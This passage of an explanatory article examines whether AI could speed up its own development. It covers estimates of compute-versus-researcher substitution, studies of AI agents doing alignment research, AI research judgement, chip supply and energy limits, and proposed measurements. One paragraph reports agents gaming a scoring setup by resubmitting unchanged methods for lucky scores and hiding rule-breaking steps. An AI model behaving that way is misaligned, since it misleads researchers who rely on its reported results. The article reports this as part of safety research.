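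Over that period computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If researchers and computing power can easily replace each other, companies should have responded by using much more computing power per employee. The *elasticity of substitution* is the percentage by which the ratio of computing power to staff rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing. With a fixed stock of computers, adding researchers can keep raising output if the elasticity is above 1, but only up to a limit if it is below 1.

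Whitfill and Wu's first estimate was 2.58. At that value, if researchers and computers contribute equally at the start, having 1,000 times as many researchers with the same computers would multiply research effort by about 330.

The second estimate was based on the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The price of each arithmetic operation was falling, but the models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

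Under the first estimate, a takeoff in software alone depends on whether the return on research is high enough to outweigh diminishing returns. Under the second, progress could accelerate only if each improvement made the next one easier to find. In that case human researchers could have started a takeoff without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had only one figure for how companies divide their computing power, a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. The second calculation therefore assumes that the number of full-size experiments a company could run never changed, although that number is one of its main inputs.

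A later estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is very different. It attributes 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024 to experiments and 10% to the final training of its models. The error would not matter if the true ratio of experiments to final training had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

The answer probably also differs between kinds of research. An engineer can test a faster version of a program on a single chip, but a new architecture that works well in small models may fail in large ones. Whitfill suggested in an online discussion that the elasticity might fall as AI research expands. Progress would then surge until the elasticity dropped below 1, and peter out after that.

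### Research done by AI systems

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) let AI agents carry out the whole cycle of research on a narrow problem. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to reduce ten faults in small language models, such as deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents. Each agent read earlier work, proposed a training method, trained a model for about half an hour and received a score. It then kept trying for up to two days. Five agents worked on each fault in parallel and shared their results. The top-scoring methods reduced all ten faults, including on tests the agents had never seen.

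For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each devising a method. Their ideas covered seven of the faults, and on all seven the best AI method beat the best human one. The agents took about six hours on average to overtake the human methods and cost around $4 an hour each, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the contest wasn't equal. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing how they performed. The AI result was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably contributed to it. More surprisingly, agents did no better when they started from a human researcher's idea than when they chose their own direction.

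In a smaller trial, agents running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Opus 4.8 itself. With only about 2,400 training examples, the model came close to the released version's scores on the same ten faults. In this case, AI did a small part of the work of making a leading model.

The agents cheated in 2.4% of 1,601 monitored runs. Some resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score by chance, and others hid a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues found and excluded these runs, which would otherwise have looked like progress.

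Anthropic reports an even larger improvement on a simpler task. It gives each new model a program that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make the program run faster. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast, and in April 2026 Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. The size of the gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so a company can't expect to train its own models 52 times as fast.

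AI systems do much worse at deciding what to work on, which doesn't come with a score as these tasks did. In August 2026 Hasan Baig, Hailey Joren and Joe Benton published *TASTE*, a test in which models choose the better of two AI safety proposals and their choices are checked against experts' ratings. Those ratings are uncertain because, as *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) notes, judgements of ideas often change once someone has carried the ideas out.

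*IdeaTaste* (2026) also measured research judgement. AI agents read the research literature up to the end of 2025 in four areas of computer science and wrote more than 90,000 proposals, which the researchers compared with papers that people published in 2026. The agents were fairly good at finding topics people went on to study, but much worse at turning them into concrete approaches. Experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI gave the lowest ratings to AI ideas that no human paper shared, which suggests that the agents didn't score badly because their ideas were ahead of their time.

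Models' judgement within a project may be improving faster. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had gone down a wrong path, and asked models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the suggestion from the best model of November 2025 to the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

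*The Tasteful Agent* also found that developers can train this kind of judgement into a model, which then completes more tasks. So poor research taste may be a temporary weakness, as Anthropic suggests. OpenAI has announced that it has an "automated research intern", which Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* describes as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company hopes to have a full AI researcher by March 2028.

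Better performance at research tasks doesn't guarantee a stronger feedback loop. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It* that a fixed training procedure can keep producing better agents that are no better at improving the procedure. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for a related reason. AI may rapidly improve the parts of training that are easy to check, then stall. For instance, if code already uses half of a chip's capacity, even perfect code could run only twice as fast.

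### AI in chip design, and the limits on supply

AI's measured contribution to hardware is smaller. Google's AlphaChip, a system that learned to arrange the blocks of circuitry on a chip, has laid out parts of several generations of the company's AI chips. But layout is only one stage of chip design, and independent researchers have disputed how much better AlphaChip is than existing methods.

Whitfill and Wu report that AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's language model agent that searches for better algorithms, cut the time needed to train a large language model on the company's existing hardware by 1%. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that gain equals about three days of ordinary progress. The result still shows that a feedback loop exists, because AlphaEvolve helped speed up the training of models like the one it runs on.

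*AI+HW 2035* (Chen, Cong and colleagues, 2026), whose authors include engineers from NVIDIA, AMD and Google, notes that AI changes within months while hardware takes years. It calls for AI to take part in every stage of chip design and sets a goal of making AI training and use 1,000 times as efficient within ten years. That would be about one doubling a year, which is fast but not accelerating. The paper presents AI-assisted design mostly as something still to be developed.

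Even a perfectly designed chip has to be made in a factory, and a new factory takes years to build. So far that delay hasn't prevented rapid growth, because companies have been spending more and making fuller use of the factories they have. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year.

Growth at that rate may not last. The International Energy Agency's 2025 report *Energy and AI* projected that data centres would roughly double their electricity use by 2030. Computing capacity couldn't keep tripling every year on that much electricity unless chips became far more efficient. Anthropic also names chip manufacturing, grid expansion and the capacity of the links between chips as possible limits on AI progress. Local opposition is another obstacle, and led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first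 three months of 2026.

AI could help with some of these problems, for example by designing chips that use less electricity. But engineers still have to build the factories and power lines, however quickly AI finds better training methods. The current limits make a rapid hardware takeoff unlikely in the next few years. They have less effect on a software takeoff, unless research turns out to need many more large experiments.

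### Measurements that would settle the matter

AI companies already have much of the missing information. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their algorithms are improving and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI systems. Outsiders can't work out the rate of improvement accurately because estimates of the computing power used in training have become much less certain for models released since 2024.

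Knowing how much companies spend on running AI researchers would let us check whether a one-point gain in a model's score meets the 15% threshold. According to one set of estimates, a model that scores one point higher is worth as much to research as 15% to 30% more copies of the old model. If companies spend their money sensibly, total research effort rises by that percentage multiplied by the share of the research budget spent on running AI. For one point to be worth 15% more research, that share would have to be about half using the highest estimate, and the whole budget using the lowest.

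A company could directly measure the effect of better models on research by randomly assigning successive versions of a model to similar teams and comparing how much research they completed. Ideally, judges who didn't know which model each team had would rate the results by their value, not by the number of experiments or lines of code.

To find out whether computing power is a bottleneck, the company could also give some teams twice the researchers, some twice the computing power, and some both. This would be expensive with human researchers, but a company could use AI researchers instead. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would expect in each case. METR also recommends asking managers about gains from AI, because managers may judge those gains more objectively than the people doing the work.

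Finally, companies could report their generation times, including how long each new model took to train, test and put to work on its successor. If better models kept raising a company's research output by more than the threshold with a fixed stock of computers, and generation times kept falling, that would be strong evidence that a software takeoff had begun. If output rose only when the company added computers, the speed of any takeoff would depend on the supply of chips and electricity.
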